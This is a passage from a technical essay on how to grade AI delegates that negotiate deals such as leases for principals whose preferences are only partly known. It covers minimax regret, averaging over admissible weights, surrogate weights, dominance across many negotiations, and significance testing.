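Savage thought that a "categorical defense" of minimax regret was out of the question. He imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and losing would cause as much regret as refusing it and missing a win. Because minimax regret ignores how likely each outcome is, he would have to decide by tossing a fair coin, even though anyone could see that the engines would probably survive.

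The lease has the same problem. C's regret reaches its maximum of 0.30 when the tenant would accept any break clause and any repairs to save a dollar. If the grader assumes that flexibility and repairs each have at least 10% of the weight, C's maximum regret falls to 0.17, while A's stays at 0.133. With a minimum of 15%, C's falls to 0.105 and C becomes the minimax choice. The result therefore depends on how plausible the grader finds a tenant who cares almost entirely about rent.

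Savage thought the rule acceptable in some practical cases. Roughly, his condition was that the minimax regret should be small compared with what other serious options might lose in circumstances that aren't extremely unlikely. A person can then defend her choice to an adviser who favors another option by saying that she knows the most she can lose. This defense is weak in the lease example, because A looks much safer than C only if the grader counts the tenant who cares about nothing but rent. Without that tenant, the two leases are about equally risky.

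Boutilier and colleagues defend maximum regret more broadly. They agree that averaging over the possible utilities can be entirely appropriate when someone has good probabilities, but argue that these are hard to obtain for a wide range of users, while bounds are much easier. Maximum regret also limits average regret, since an average can't exceed the largest value. A's expected regret on the original scale will therefore be at most 0.133, whatever probabilities a grader later adopts for the tenant's weightings.

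They also report that some clients want a guarantee. Companies that used automated tools to buy supplies objected to the chance that they had missed a better deal, even when the odds were low. A good average is little comfort to a client whose own deal turned out badly. The software may be able to reduce a high maximum regret by using regret to choose further questions.

These defenses concern how to make a choice, and they apply less well to judging a delegate's choice afterwards. A cautious adviser may reasonably plan for an unlikely client, but a grader who takes 0.30 off a delegate's score because its client might have cared only about rent is penalizing it for a remote possibility. Stating the weighting that produces the maximum regret, as the table of ranges does, lets readers decide how seriously to take that figure.

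### Finding out what the landlord would have signed

All these figures depend on the list of attainable deals. If the landlord would never have gone as low as \$1,550, A drops off the list and C's maximum regret falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The delegate that signed C would then have done well, and a grader who included A would have faulted it for missing a lease it couldn't have gotten.

When the test designer wrote the counterparty's rules, she can compute the list. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this in ContractSim, where language models negotiate supply contracts, such as one between a caterer and a customer. One of its benchmarks assumes that both sides reveal everything and that the other side accepts any contract worth more to it than some threshold. A program finds the best such contract for the first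 side, and repeating this for different thresholds gives the best possible trade-offs between the two sides.

Sajja and colleagues describe this as an upper bound, because negotiators with private information have reasons to conceal it and generally can't reach such efficient deals. Regret measured against it includes losses that come from not knowing the other side's private information. They therefore add a second benchmark, produced by two simple programs that keep their information private and lower their demands as the deadline approaches. Because the programs negotiate under the same conditions as the AI delegates, a delegate's shortfall against them is harder to attribute to hidden information. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to fall short of this benchmark too, especially when prices and deliveries were very uncertain.

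ContractSim also uses the record of offers, which a grader would have after a real negotiation. Its acceptance regret measure compares each accepted contract with feasible offers made earlier in the talks. Acceptance regret ranged from 0% to 27.8% for models in the customer's role and from 13.7% to 31.5% for those in the supplier's role. Models in both roles often passed over a better proposal before settling for a worse one. The agreements left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a deal in 15.1% of cases, which is a good reason to keep "no deal" on the list of alternatives whenever the principal could have walked away.

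The grader can't tell from the recorded offers what else the landlord would have accepted. If a language model plays the landlord, she can find out by replaying the negotiation, but a limited number of replays leaves some doubt. If the model refuses a lease in all 50 replays, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 6%. The grader also has to decide how often the landlord must accept a lease for it to count as attainable. If the landlord is human, she has to use similar leases in the area to estimate what the landlord would have accepted, which is even less reliable.

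Regret compares the signed deal with the best one on the list, so adding a lease can raise the regret but never lower it. If the grader includes a single attractive lease by mistake, the benchmark can rise, and the other entries won't offset the error.

This suggests using two lists. The grader can compute the certain loss from a short list of deals the landlord clearly would have signed, and the maximum regret from a long list of every deal he might plausibly have signed. If the short list contains only attainable deals and the long list contains all of them, the delegate's true regret lies between the two figures. If the certain loss is above zero, the grader's optimism about the landlord can't explain it.

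### When neither side knows what the other wants

So far, we have treated the landlord's willingness to sign as something the grader may or may not know. But the delegate usually had to choose its offers without knowing it.

Suppose a tenant would pay up to \$1,750 a month, and the landlord's lowest acceptable rent is either \$1,550 or \$1,650. Her delegate doesn't know which, and it can make only one offer. If it offers \$1,550 and the landlord needs \$1,650, she loses a flat she could have rented for \$100 a month less than her limit. If it offers \$1,650 and the landlord would have taken \$1,550, she overpays by \$100 a month. Both offers therefore have a maximum regret of \$100. The delegate can reduce its maximum expected regret to \$50 by tossing a fair coin between them, but it can't guarantee zero regret. A grader who later learns the landlord's limit and counts the full \$100 against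 the delegate partly blames it for a risk it couldn't avoid.

The landlord may be reasoning about the tenant in the same way. In *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, Hyafil and Boutilier (2012) study games in which each player knows only a set of possible utility functions for the others, without probabilities. Given the others' strategies, a player can work out the most she might regret each of her own, across all the utility functions the others might have. In a minimax-regret equilibrium, every player's strategy minimises this maximum regret, given the strategies of the rest. Hyafil and Boutilier prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium if players may randomise.

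They also use regret to design the rules of a game. In one example, an arbitrator must decide who gets a painting after a divorce. The husband and wife may each value it at 100 if strongly attached to it, or at 2 if only weakly attached. The arbitrator can give it to either of them, put it in a museum (worth half as much to each) or burn it (worth −10 to each). He wants the highest total value, but the couple might exaggerate how much they value the painting.

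Without payments, the arbitrator minimises his maximum regret with rules that have him burn the painting about 9% of the time when both people claim a strong attachment. The threat makes exaggeration less attractive. His regret is largest, at 27.7, when only one of them truly cares, because the other still has a 23% chance of getting the painting. If the two can pay each other, the arbitrator can reduce his regret to zero.

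A similar loss may be unavoidable when two delegates bargain, because each side has reasons to hide how much it cares about each issue. But Hyafil and Boutilier assume that each player knows its own utility function. The tenant's delegate doesn't know the landlord's preferences and knows only some of the tenant's, so a full analysis would have to take the worst case over both sets of preferences.

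### Ratios instead of differences

Regret is the difference between two values, but researchers in social choice, who study how to combine many people's preferences, often use a ratio called distortion instead. For the lease, distortion is the value of the best attainable deal divided by the value of the signed one, under the admissible utility function that makes this ratio largest. It is 1.29 for A, 1.50 for C and E, 1.80 for B and 2.25 for D. Multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so distortion doesn't require a common unit. Adding a constant does change the ratio, but it leaves regret the same.

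AI researchers have recently applied distortion to training from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers without saying how strong their preferences are. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines a model's distortion as its worst-case welfare ratio over all the reward functions that could have produced the observed comparisons, much as a grader considers every utility consistent with a briefing. Welfare here is the average over many people, not the value to one principal.

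*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, achieves the best possible guarantee, a distortion of roughly $\beta/2$, where $\beta$ is higher when people choose more consistently. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the guaranteed distortion is about 2.34. The trained model would then provide at least about 43% of the benchmark's average utility, however strongly people felt about the answers they compared.

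## Averaging over the admissible utilities

Under maximum regret, a single improbable weighting of the tenant's preferences can determine a delegate's grade. A grader can limit that weighting's influence by assigning a probability to every admissible weighting and averaging over them. This produces a complete ranking of the leases, but the ranking depends on where she gets the probabilities.

### Counting how often each lease comes first

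*SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis for people who haven't stated their preferences. The method finds the weights that would make each option the best. *A multiple criteria decision model* (Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen, 1999) applied it to plans for Helsinki's harbor, where the analysts couldn't use the decision-makers' preferences.

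A computer estimates the shares by drawing a weighting at random, recording the ranking of the options, and repeating. Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, gives a recipe for drawing the weights evenly. For three issues, the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 and cuts the interval at those points. The lengths of the three pieces are the weights. If the numbers are 0.25 and 0.85, the pieces are 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. The tenant has ranked the issues, so the longest piece goes to rent and the shortest to repairs. A wins this draw with a score of 0.635. Tervonen calculates that 9,604 draws put each share within one percentage point of its true value with 95% confidence, however many issues there are.

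For the five leases, the exact shares are areas of the triangle, rounded here to the nearest percent.

| Deal | First | Second | Third | Average weights when first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 7% | 35% | (0.706, 0.216, 0.078) |
| B | 17% | 22% | 30% | (0.506, 0.420, 0.074) |
| C | 25% | 54% | 21% | (0.463, 0.326, 0.211) |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |
| E | 0% | 17% | 15% | None |

A deal's share of first places is its acceptability index. *SMAA-2* extended the count to the lower places, which matters here because A is nearly always either first or third, while C is in the top two 79% of the time. The weights in the last column are called central weights in SMAA. Even a grader who distrusts the percentages can show these weights to the tenant and ask which row best matches her preferences. A third measure, the confidence factor, is the probability that a deal comes first at its own central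 weights when its scores are uncertain. Here the scores are known, so it is 1 for A, B and C.

Counting also deals with lease F, which passes the dominance test but has an acceptability index of only about half a percent.

The index has its own weakness in that similar deals split the count of first places. Suppose the landlord would also have signed a near copy of A, with scores of 0.88, 0.25 and 0.3. A's share of first places would fall from 58% to 38%, though its value to every tenant would be unchanged. The index also ignores the size of each win, so a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.3.

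### Averaging the values

Averaging each lease's value avoids both problems. With additive utility and known scores, the grader doesn't even need the simulation:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(x)]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i w_i s_i(x)\Bigr]=\sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]\,s_i(x).$$

The scores are the same in every draw, so the average value of a lease is its value at the average weights, whatever the probability distribution over the weights. If the probability is spread evenly over a triangle, the average weights are the average of the three corners, which here is (0.611, 0.278, 0.111). At these weights A is worth 0.639, C 0.600, B 0.572, E 0.533 and D 0.472.

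These are the rank-order centroid weights, which Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, attributes to work by Barron in 1992. For $n$ ranked issues, the weight of the issue in place $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\frac{1}{j}.$$

The formula follows from the weights at the corners. At corner $j$, each of the top $j$ issues has weight $1/j$ and the others have weight zero. The issue in place $i$ therefore has weight $1/j$ at each corner $j \ge i$ and zero at the earlier corners.

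Averaging the corners gives the correct average for a complete ranking of the issues, but not for every set of statements. If the tenant added that rent matters at most twice as much as flexibility, the area of admissible weights would have four corners. Their average gives flexibility a weight of 0.354, but the average over the whole area is 0.361. The gap is small here, and the grader can avoid it by averaging random draws from the area instead.

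### How often stand-in weights pick the right deal

Several other formulas turn a ranking of issues into weights. Rank sum makes the weights proportional to 3, 2 and 1, and rank reciprocal makes them proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Sum reciprocal combines the two. The weights from all of these formulas are consistent with what the tenant said.

| Formula | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
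| Centroid | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | **0.639** | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 | **0.600** | 0.564 | **0.600** |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.522, 0.304, 0.174 | 0.583 | 0.574 | **0.600** |
| Rank sum | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.583 | **0.600** |

A goes from first of the three to last, so the choice of formula matters a good deal. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, evaluated three such formulas and found all of them "surprisingly efficacious" at picking the best option, with the centroid the most accurate.

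Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, describe how Barron and Barrett's simulations work. The computer simulates a person by drawing her true weights at random, and draws random scores for a list of options. Each formula receives only the order of her weights. A formula scores a hit if it picks the option that ranks first under her true weights.

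Danielson and Ekenberg ran two million such cases, generating the simulated people's weights in two ways. The first draws the weights uniformly from all combinations that add up to 1, as Barron and Barrett did. The second draws each weight independently between 0 and 100, then rescales them to add up to 1. The hit rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Issues and options | Centroid, even spread | Centroid, independent draws | Sum reciprocal, even spread | Sum reciprocal, independent draws |
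|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 90.2 | 87.3 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| 3 and 15 | 79.1 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 80.6 |
| 12 and 12 | 83.4 | 73.4 | 80.2 | 81.7 |

The centroid wins only when the simulated people fit its assumption that weights are evenly spread. Its success in the earlier study is therefore partly a result of how that study simulated people. When weights are evenly spread, the centroid is the average of the true weights, so no rule that uses only their order can lose less value on average.

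A miss doesn't necessarily lose much value. Barron and Barrett also measured the value lost, but Danielson and Ekenberg left it out after finding that it closely tracked the hit rate. In the lease example, A scores highest at the centroid. It is the wrong lease for 42% of the triangle, but the average loss is only 0.023.

The simulations also draw each option's scores independently, but a landlord who gives way on rent usually wants something in return, which leaves negotiated deals closer in value. I therefore expect misses on real leases to be more frequent but smaller.

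Getting more information from the principal helps more than improving the formula. Danielson and Ekenberg also let the invented people say whether one issue was slightly more, clearly more or much more important than the next. Averaged over both ways of inventing people, the best method that used these answers had a hit rate of 86.9%, compared with 82.8% for sum reciprocal and 81.3% for the centroid.

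Testing the formulas on real people would be better. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight of them with a large sample of weights elicited in practice. Sum reciprocal came closest on average. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one before did as well on three of the four measures, and rank sum was generally next. All three put C first in the lease example, while the centroid puts A first. The people in the sample may not resemble tenants, but their weights are still better evidence than those of invented people.

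### Expected regret and the unlucky tail

The grader can also average regret instead of value. The expected regret of deal $x$ is

$$ER(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_y u(y)-u(x)\bigr].$$

The value of the best attainable deal doesn't depend on which deal the delegate signed, so expected regret ranks deals exactly as average value does. The advantage of expected regret is that zero means the delegate couldn't have done better. The grader can also use a quantile, such as the level that regret stays below in 95% of the draws. These figures are for an even spread over the admissible utilities.

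| Deal | Expected regret | 95% quantile | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.023 | 0.095 | 0.133 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.288 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.062 | 0.213 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.190 | 0.388 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.20 |

Expected regret ranks E behind B and C, which seems right for a lease that is never the best. The quantile is a compromise with the worst case and keeps some of its faults, since it still ranks E ahead of both, as maximum regret does.

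*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses quantiles for robots that learn a task by watching a person. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from her actions. The method draws many reward functions, with probabilities that depend on how well each explains her actions, and computes the robot's regret under each one. It then reports a high quantile of these regrets, with a margin for the limited number of draws.

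In simulated navigation tasks with a single demonstration, the bound on the 95% quantile of regret averaged 0.94 and was at least as large as the true regret in 98% of trials. An older theoretical guarantee gave a bound of 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

They also ranked three simulated drivers after one demonstration of safe driving. One driver avoided collisions but preferred the right lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. The quantile ranked them correctly. A worst-case bound put the safe driver last, behind the one trying to crash, because the bound had to cover the possibility that the person cared only about which lane the car was in.

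The worst-case bound considered every possible reward function, including ones that the demonstration made very unlikely, so this is a weaker case against worst-case grading than it looks. Maximum regret over the admissible utilities at least excludes any utility the principal has ruled out.

The quantile depends on how much the grader trusts the person's behavior. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time but configured the method for a nearly perfect demonstrator, the bound often fell below the true regret. A grader who takes a tenant's hasty answers too literally could also get a bound that is too low.

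A quantile also doesn't measure how bad the results beyond it are. Later work often uses conditional value at risk instead, which is the average of the worst cases. For the worst 5% of the triangle, that average is about 0.11 for A and 0.24 for C. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) chooses a policy by a weighted sum of its average result and this tail average. It warns that considering only the tail can produce absurd caution, such as a car that never merges onto a busy highway. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses quantile bounds to judge whether a person has given enough demonstrations.

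A grader can average a delegate's score over the admissible utilities even if the delegate did not reason with probabilities. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same point about learning algorithms, whose regret it measures under an assumed distribution of environments.

### What an even spread assumes

All the lease figures so far treat equal areas of the triangle as equally likely. Danielson links this to the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities when nothing favors one possibility over another. But there are many ways to spread probability evenly. The three below are all consistent with the tenant's statement.

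| What the grader spreads evenly | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| The weights, with rent scored from \$1,800 to \$1,550 | 70% | 13% | 17% |
| The other two weights as fractions of the rent weight | 31% | 23% | 46% |

The second row changes only the rent scale, which now covers just the rents in the five leases. The possible tenants and their trade-offs are the same as before, but more of the probability falls on tenants who care mainly about rent. Tervonen warns against arbitrary scaling for this reason.

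The third row uses Danielson and Ekenberg's independent draws. The average weights become (0.523, 0.324, 0.153), so C is worth 0.600 on average, and A and B about 0.582 each. In money, A is worth about \$16 a month more than C on average if the weights are evenly spread, and \$33 less if the fractions are evenly spread. The tenant said nothing to favor either assumption. Each is a claim about what she wants, even if it is called neutral, and here the choice between them decides which delegate wins.

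Spreading weight evenly over the admissible utilities is a choice about which rankings count for more, but it is easy to overlook because the output looks like a measurement. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) makes such a choice explicit. It gives more influence to simulated rankings that treat social groups more equally, and the acceptability indices shift accordingly.

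### Where better probabilities could come from

One source of weights is other principals. If a letting service had elicited weights from a thousand earlier tenants, the grader could select the tenants who ranked the issues in the same order as the current one and use their weights instead of random draws. This is better than an even spread if the earlier tenants resemble the current one, but, like any survey, it may misrepresent someone unusual.

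The tenant's own less certain remarks are another source. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) starts from a central weighting and assigns less probability to weightings farther from it, choosing the distribution that best fits the person's comparisons. In 1,000 simulated cases, each with a person who had a single true weighting, an even spread of probability misjudged the chance that one option beats another by 0.355 on average, compared with 0.147 for the most accurate inferred distribution. But the even spread ignored the person's answers, so much of the improvement may come from using those answers at all.

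When neither source is available, the grader can test how much the assumption matters. This is easier for averages than for acceptability indices, because only the average weights affect the result. A beats C on average whenever $0.3w_1>0.4w_2+0.3w_3$ at the average weights. A grader unsure whether to spread the weights evenly or the fractions evenly would still favor A unless she gave the fractions more than about 68% of her confidence. A's lead is therefore fairly comfortable if she finds the two equally plausible, though weights elicited from real people point the other way.

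The grader can also report only what holds under all the plausible distributions, without picking one. *Inducing a probability distribution* describes a 2016 method by Corrente and colleagues that does this. It keeps every distribution that fits the person's tentative statements and identifies which preferences hold under all of them and which hold under at least one. C beats B on average under both of the distributions the grader was undecided between, while A and C remain unranked.

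The wider the set of distributions, the fewer pairs of deals the grader can rank. If she admits every distribution over the triangle, the set includes those that put all the probability on a single weighting. One deal then beats another on average under every distribution only if it is at least as good under every admissible utility, and a deal's largest expected regret is its maximum regret. So to rank more pairs than the dominance test does, she has to rule out some distributions, and she needs a reason for each one.

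## Comparing delegates over many negotiations

A grader can also rank more delegates by comparing them over several negotiations, without assuming more about how likely each weighting is. A tenant who sends a delegate to negotiate several leases applies the same trade-offs to each, unless she changes her mind. Adding up the deals may therefore let the grader compare deals that can't be ranked one at a time.

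### Add first, then look for the worst case

Suppose the tenant moves twice, and each time the landlord would sign the same five leases. One delegate brings back lease A for the first move and lease B for the second. A's maximum regret is 0.133 and B's is 0.40, but the tenant must have lost less than the sum, 0.533. A's regret is highest if she weights the three issues equally and B's is highest if she cares only about rent, and both can't be true of her.

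The grader therefore has to add the regrets under each utility function and only then look for the largest total. For deals $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from negotiations with attainable sets $X_1,\dots,X_n$,

$$\max_{u\in U}\ \sum_{t=1}^{n}\Bigl[\max_{y\in X_t}u(y)-u(x_t)\Bigr]\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{n}MR(x_t).$$

The left side is the maximum regret of the whole record. It equals the right side only if one utility function is the worst case for every deal. Here are the total regrets at the three corners of the tenant's set.

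| Leases signed | All weight on rent | Rent and flexibility only | Equal weights | Maximum regret of the total | Sum of separate maximums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.40 | 0.533 |
| C, then C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| E, then E | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The delegate that signed E twice and the one that signed A and B have equal correct totals, although the last column would put the first well ahead. Signing E twice also loses the tenant at least 0.16 whatever her weights, while signing A and B may have lost her nothing, since they tie for best at the weighting (0.6, 0.4, 0).

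Dominance works the same way. Suppose one delegate gets A and then C, and another gets E and then B. A beats E under every admissible weighting, but the comparison between C and B is unresolved, because B is 0.05 ahead for a tenant who splits her weight between rent and flexibility. For that same tenant, A is 0.05 ahead of E, which exactly offsets B's lead over C. Over both negotiations, the first delegate leads by 0.30, 0 and 0.10 at the three corners, so it dominates.

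Comb ​ining two unresolved comparisons can settle which delegate did better. Suppose one delegate signs A and then B, while another signs B and then E, and the grader can't rank them on either lease alone. B counts equally in both totals and cancels, which leaves A against E, and A is better. A delegate that dominates in every negotiation also dominates on the total.

All this assumes that the deals' combined value is the sum of their separate values. That might not hold if the tenant rented both flats at once and had to pay both rents from one salary. The grader also has to use the same scale for each issue in every negotiation, because the weights change if the second landlord's rents are scaled separately. If the second negotiation is about something else, such as a used car, the tenant's statement about leases doesn't limit her weights there. The worst cases are then independent, and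 adding the separate maximums is correct, provided that both are in a common unit such as dollars.

The total also rewards hedging. Over 13 leases, a delegate that signs A nine times and C four times has a maximum regret of 1.2, compared with 1.73 for one that always signs A. The mixture protects the tenant against the grader's worst case, but unless she values A and C equally, she would have done better if the delegate had signed the one she prefers all 13 times. Asking her which she prefers would therefore have been more useful than mixing.

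### Choices that no single tenant would make

Calculating the certain loss separately for each negotiation can understate the least a principal could have lost overall, just as calculating the maximum separately overstates the most. Suppose the second landlord offers different leases from the first and would sign either H, with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, or J, with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The delegate signs A with the first landlord and J with the second.

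Each choice looks defensible. A is the best of the original five for a tenant who cares mostly about rent, and J beats H for a tenant with equal weights. But C and H together would have scored 1.5, 0.9 and 0.9, while A and J together score 1.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The tenant is worse off by 0.1 on every issue because the delegate gave up a lot on other issues to get low rent in one negotiation, then accepted higher rent for too little in return in the other. Her certain loss is zero for each lease alone but 0.10 over the two negotiations, and the grader can prove this without knowing her order of importance.

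A test suite that repeats one list of leases can't detect this. Leases A, B and C are all worth exactly 0.600 at the weighting (0.56, 0.36, 0.08), so any sequence of the three might have been perfect for a principal with that weighting. The suite has to vary the exchange rates between issues from one negotiation to the next.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* considers the extreme case, in which the options include every possible direction of trade-off. If weightings are vectors of length 1 and someone chooses the option $x$ when the true weights are $w$, the regret is $1-w\cdot x$, which is half the squared distance between the two vectors. A regret of at most $\varepsilon^2/2$ therefore guarantees that the weights behind the choice are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. For example, a maximum regret of 0.005 puts them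 within 0.1. Real landlords don't offer every possible trade-off, but a suite with varied leases comes closer to testing whether a delegate understands the tenant.

### When the delegates serve different people

Most test suites have many principals, each with her own set of admissible utilities. Suppose the delegate that signed A and B did so for two different tenants who gave the same order of importance. The first could have equal weights while the second cares only about rent, so the total could really reach 0.533. Adding their losses also requires a common scale for both people.

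If the two tenants can have different weights, we also can no longer conclude that A and B together are better than B and E. One delegate got A for the first tenant and B for the second, while the other would have got B for the first and E for the second. The first delegate's combined lead could be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.57.

Without adding across people, the grader can say that one delegate dominates another if it does at least as well for every principal under all of her admissible utilities, and better for at least one principal. This is a partial order, and it ranks fewer pairs of delegates as principals are added, since a single unresolved comparison can block a ranking. A count is usually more informative. If one delegate dominates another for 30 of 100 tenants, is dominated for 5 and is unresolved for 65, then it serves between 30% and 95% of them at least as well. The range is wide,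 but the grader hasn't invented any preferences. The grader can also report the certain losses and maximum regrets as distributions, which show whether a delegate has many small failures or a few very large ones.

### Telling a real lead from luck

A delegate's results vary from one negotiation to the next, so an observed lead may be luck. For additive utilities with known scores, the grader computes one delegate's lead over the other at each corner in every negotiation, averages the leads at each corner, and runs a one-sided test on each average at the 5% level. She declares dominance only if the delegate is significantly ahead at every corner. She doesn't need to correct for running several tests, because a delegate that doesn't truly lead everywhere is level or behind at some corner, and its chance of passing the test there is at most 5%.

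If the lead at the weakest corner averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the grader needs about 100 negotiations for an 80% chance of detecting it. No number of negotiations can confirm a true lead of zero, like that of A and C over E and B at the second corner. The grader can instead decide beforehand on a shortfall too small to matter, say 0.02, and test whether the delegate is worse by more than that.

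The negotiations also have to be independent. A hundred replays with one landlord mostly show how well the delegate negotiates with that landlord. If the aim is to generalise to new principals, 50 negotiations for each of 20 principals are closer to 20 independent observations than to 1,000.

The problem is harder when the grader leaves the issue scores open or lets the issues interact. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022) developed a method for comparing classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as spam and not spam. Data sets take the place of negotiations, and quality criteria such as accuracy replace issues. Dominance is defined as it is for deals, except that it compares expected utility over the data sets. The admissible utilities are all those that assign higher values to better results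 and, where a criterion has meaningful units, larger gains in value to larger improvements. A linear program again finds the smallest lead.

To judge whether chance could explain that lead, the researchers pool the two classifiers' results, randomly reassign them between the classifiers and solve the program again, repeating this 1,000 times. The result is significant if the smallest lead in the real data is larger than at least 95% of those in the shuffled data. A significant result is evidence against the hypothesis that the second classifier dominates the first (or that the two perform alike), but it is not evidence that the first dominates the second. Jansen and colleagues would have preferred to test that stronger claim but found the mathematics too difficult.

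The researchers compared eight classifiers on 16 data sets by three criteria. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was clearly the best in the sample. But only one of the 56 possible comparisons was significant, and none was after correction for the number of comparisons. One reason is that the smallest lead is exactly zero whenever one classifier dominates, so the test can't distinguish narrow dominance from wide. Requiring every improvement to be worth at least 0.00001 avoids this problem, and the researchers then count 11 comparisons as significant. The strictest correction, which divides the 5% significance level equally among all 56, would leave four. A grader comparing delegates on 16 negotiations would probably also find few significant differences.

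The method does better with more data. In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024) compared seven classifiers on 80 data sets by accuracy, training time and running time. If a classifier must at least match another on every criterion in every data set to beat it, all seven remain undominated. Comparing expected utilities over the whole collection leaves only three. As in the lease example, this comparison rules out more candidates because a strong result on one data set can make up for a weak one on another. It also assumes that a single utility function applies throughout, so a grader shouldn't pool results this way across tenants who want different things.

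The later work also tests a more modest claim, that no rival dominates a given classifier, and proves that the test becomes reliable as data accumulate. A developer could use it to show that a cheap delegate is still the right choice for some principals. However, its results can be fragile. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to 50 prompts, comparing human writing with five ways of generating text from a language model. None of the five dominated the human writing, but this result would lose its significance if more than one prompt had come from a different source than the test assumes. For the support vector machine, one of the seven classifiers, the finding that four rivals didn't dominate it could remain significant even if 7 of the 80 data sets had come from a different source.

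Even in a large sample, one small disadvantage can block dominance. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) illustrates this with two groups of online sellers, built so that one had a much better record of fulfilling orders. The paper's remedy is to cap the weight that any one part of the comparison can get. Without a cap, C doesn't dominate B. But if the grader treats each tenant as a blend of the three corners and lets no corner make up more than 40% of the blend, C is ahead by at least 0.013. She then has to justify the cap to the reader, as she would any minimum weight.

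### Measures from multi-objective reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning train software by trial and error towards several goals at once, often without knowing how a user will weigh them. The training produces a set of policies, and the user picks one afterwards. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, judged such sets by their value to the user. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) credits them with two measures, for which *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) gives these formulas:

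$$EU(\Pi)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\Bigl[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}v_w^{\pi}\Bigr],\qquad MUL(\Pi)=\max_{w}\Bigl(v_w^{*}-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}v_w^{\pi}\Bigr).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies, $v_w^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ at weights $w$, and $v_w^{*}$ is the highest value any policy could reach. Expected utility is the average value and maximum utility loss is the maximum regret, except that in both cases the user gets the best policy in the set for her own weights.

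A delegate that has already signed leaves the tenant no choice, so its set has one member and these measures reduce to the ones in earlier sections. The measures are more useful for a delegate that reports back before signing. Suppose such a delegate can get either A or C and lets the tenant choose. Its maximum utility loss is 0.05, for a tenant who would have wanted B, compared with 0.133 for a delegate that always signs A.

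The formulas assume that the user ends up with the right policy. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead averages what the software actually achieves when given each weighting. This is safer for scoring delegates, because a delegate may sign A for a tenant who asked for C, even when it could have got C.

Researchers now usually report expected utility alongside hypervolume, the volume of possible results that a set of policies beats, measured from a reference point. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that the choice of this point can greatly change the result, and a tenant would struggle to say what a volume means for her. Expected utility needs no reference point, but it does need probabilities for the weights. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based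 on Decomposition* (2023) spreads them uniformly, and *Momba* (2026) uses 100 equally spaced weightings. Both therefore treat all weightings as equally likely, the assumption that decided between A and C in the lease example. The practical guide recommends expected utility for software that will serve many different users, where the probabilities describe an actual population that a grader could survey.

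A delegate can also earn a good average by ignoring its instructions and bringing everyone a decent compromise. *Controllability* argues that the usual measures don't fully capture whether software adapts to preferences, and proposes measures based on rank correlation. For the lease, a grader could write a series of briefings in which rent matters more and more, and check whether the rents the delegate negotiates fall in the same order. She wouldn't need to know anyone's exact weights.

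### Hiding statements and checking the verdicts

A grader could find out how well set-based scoring works by starting with people whose preferences she knows in detail.

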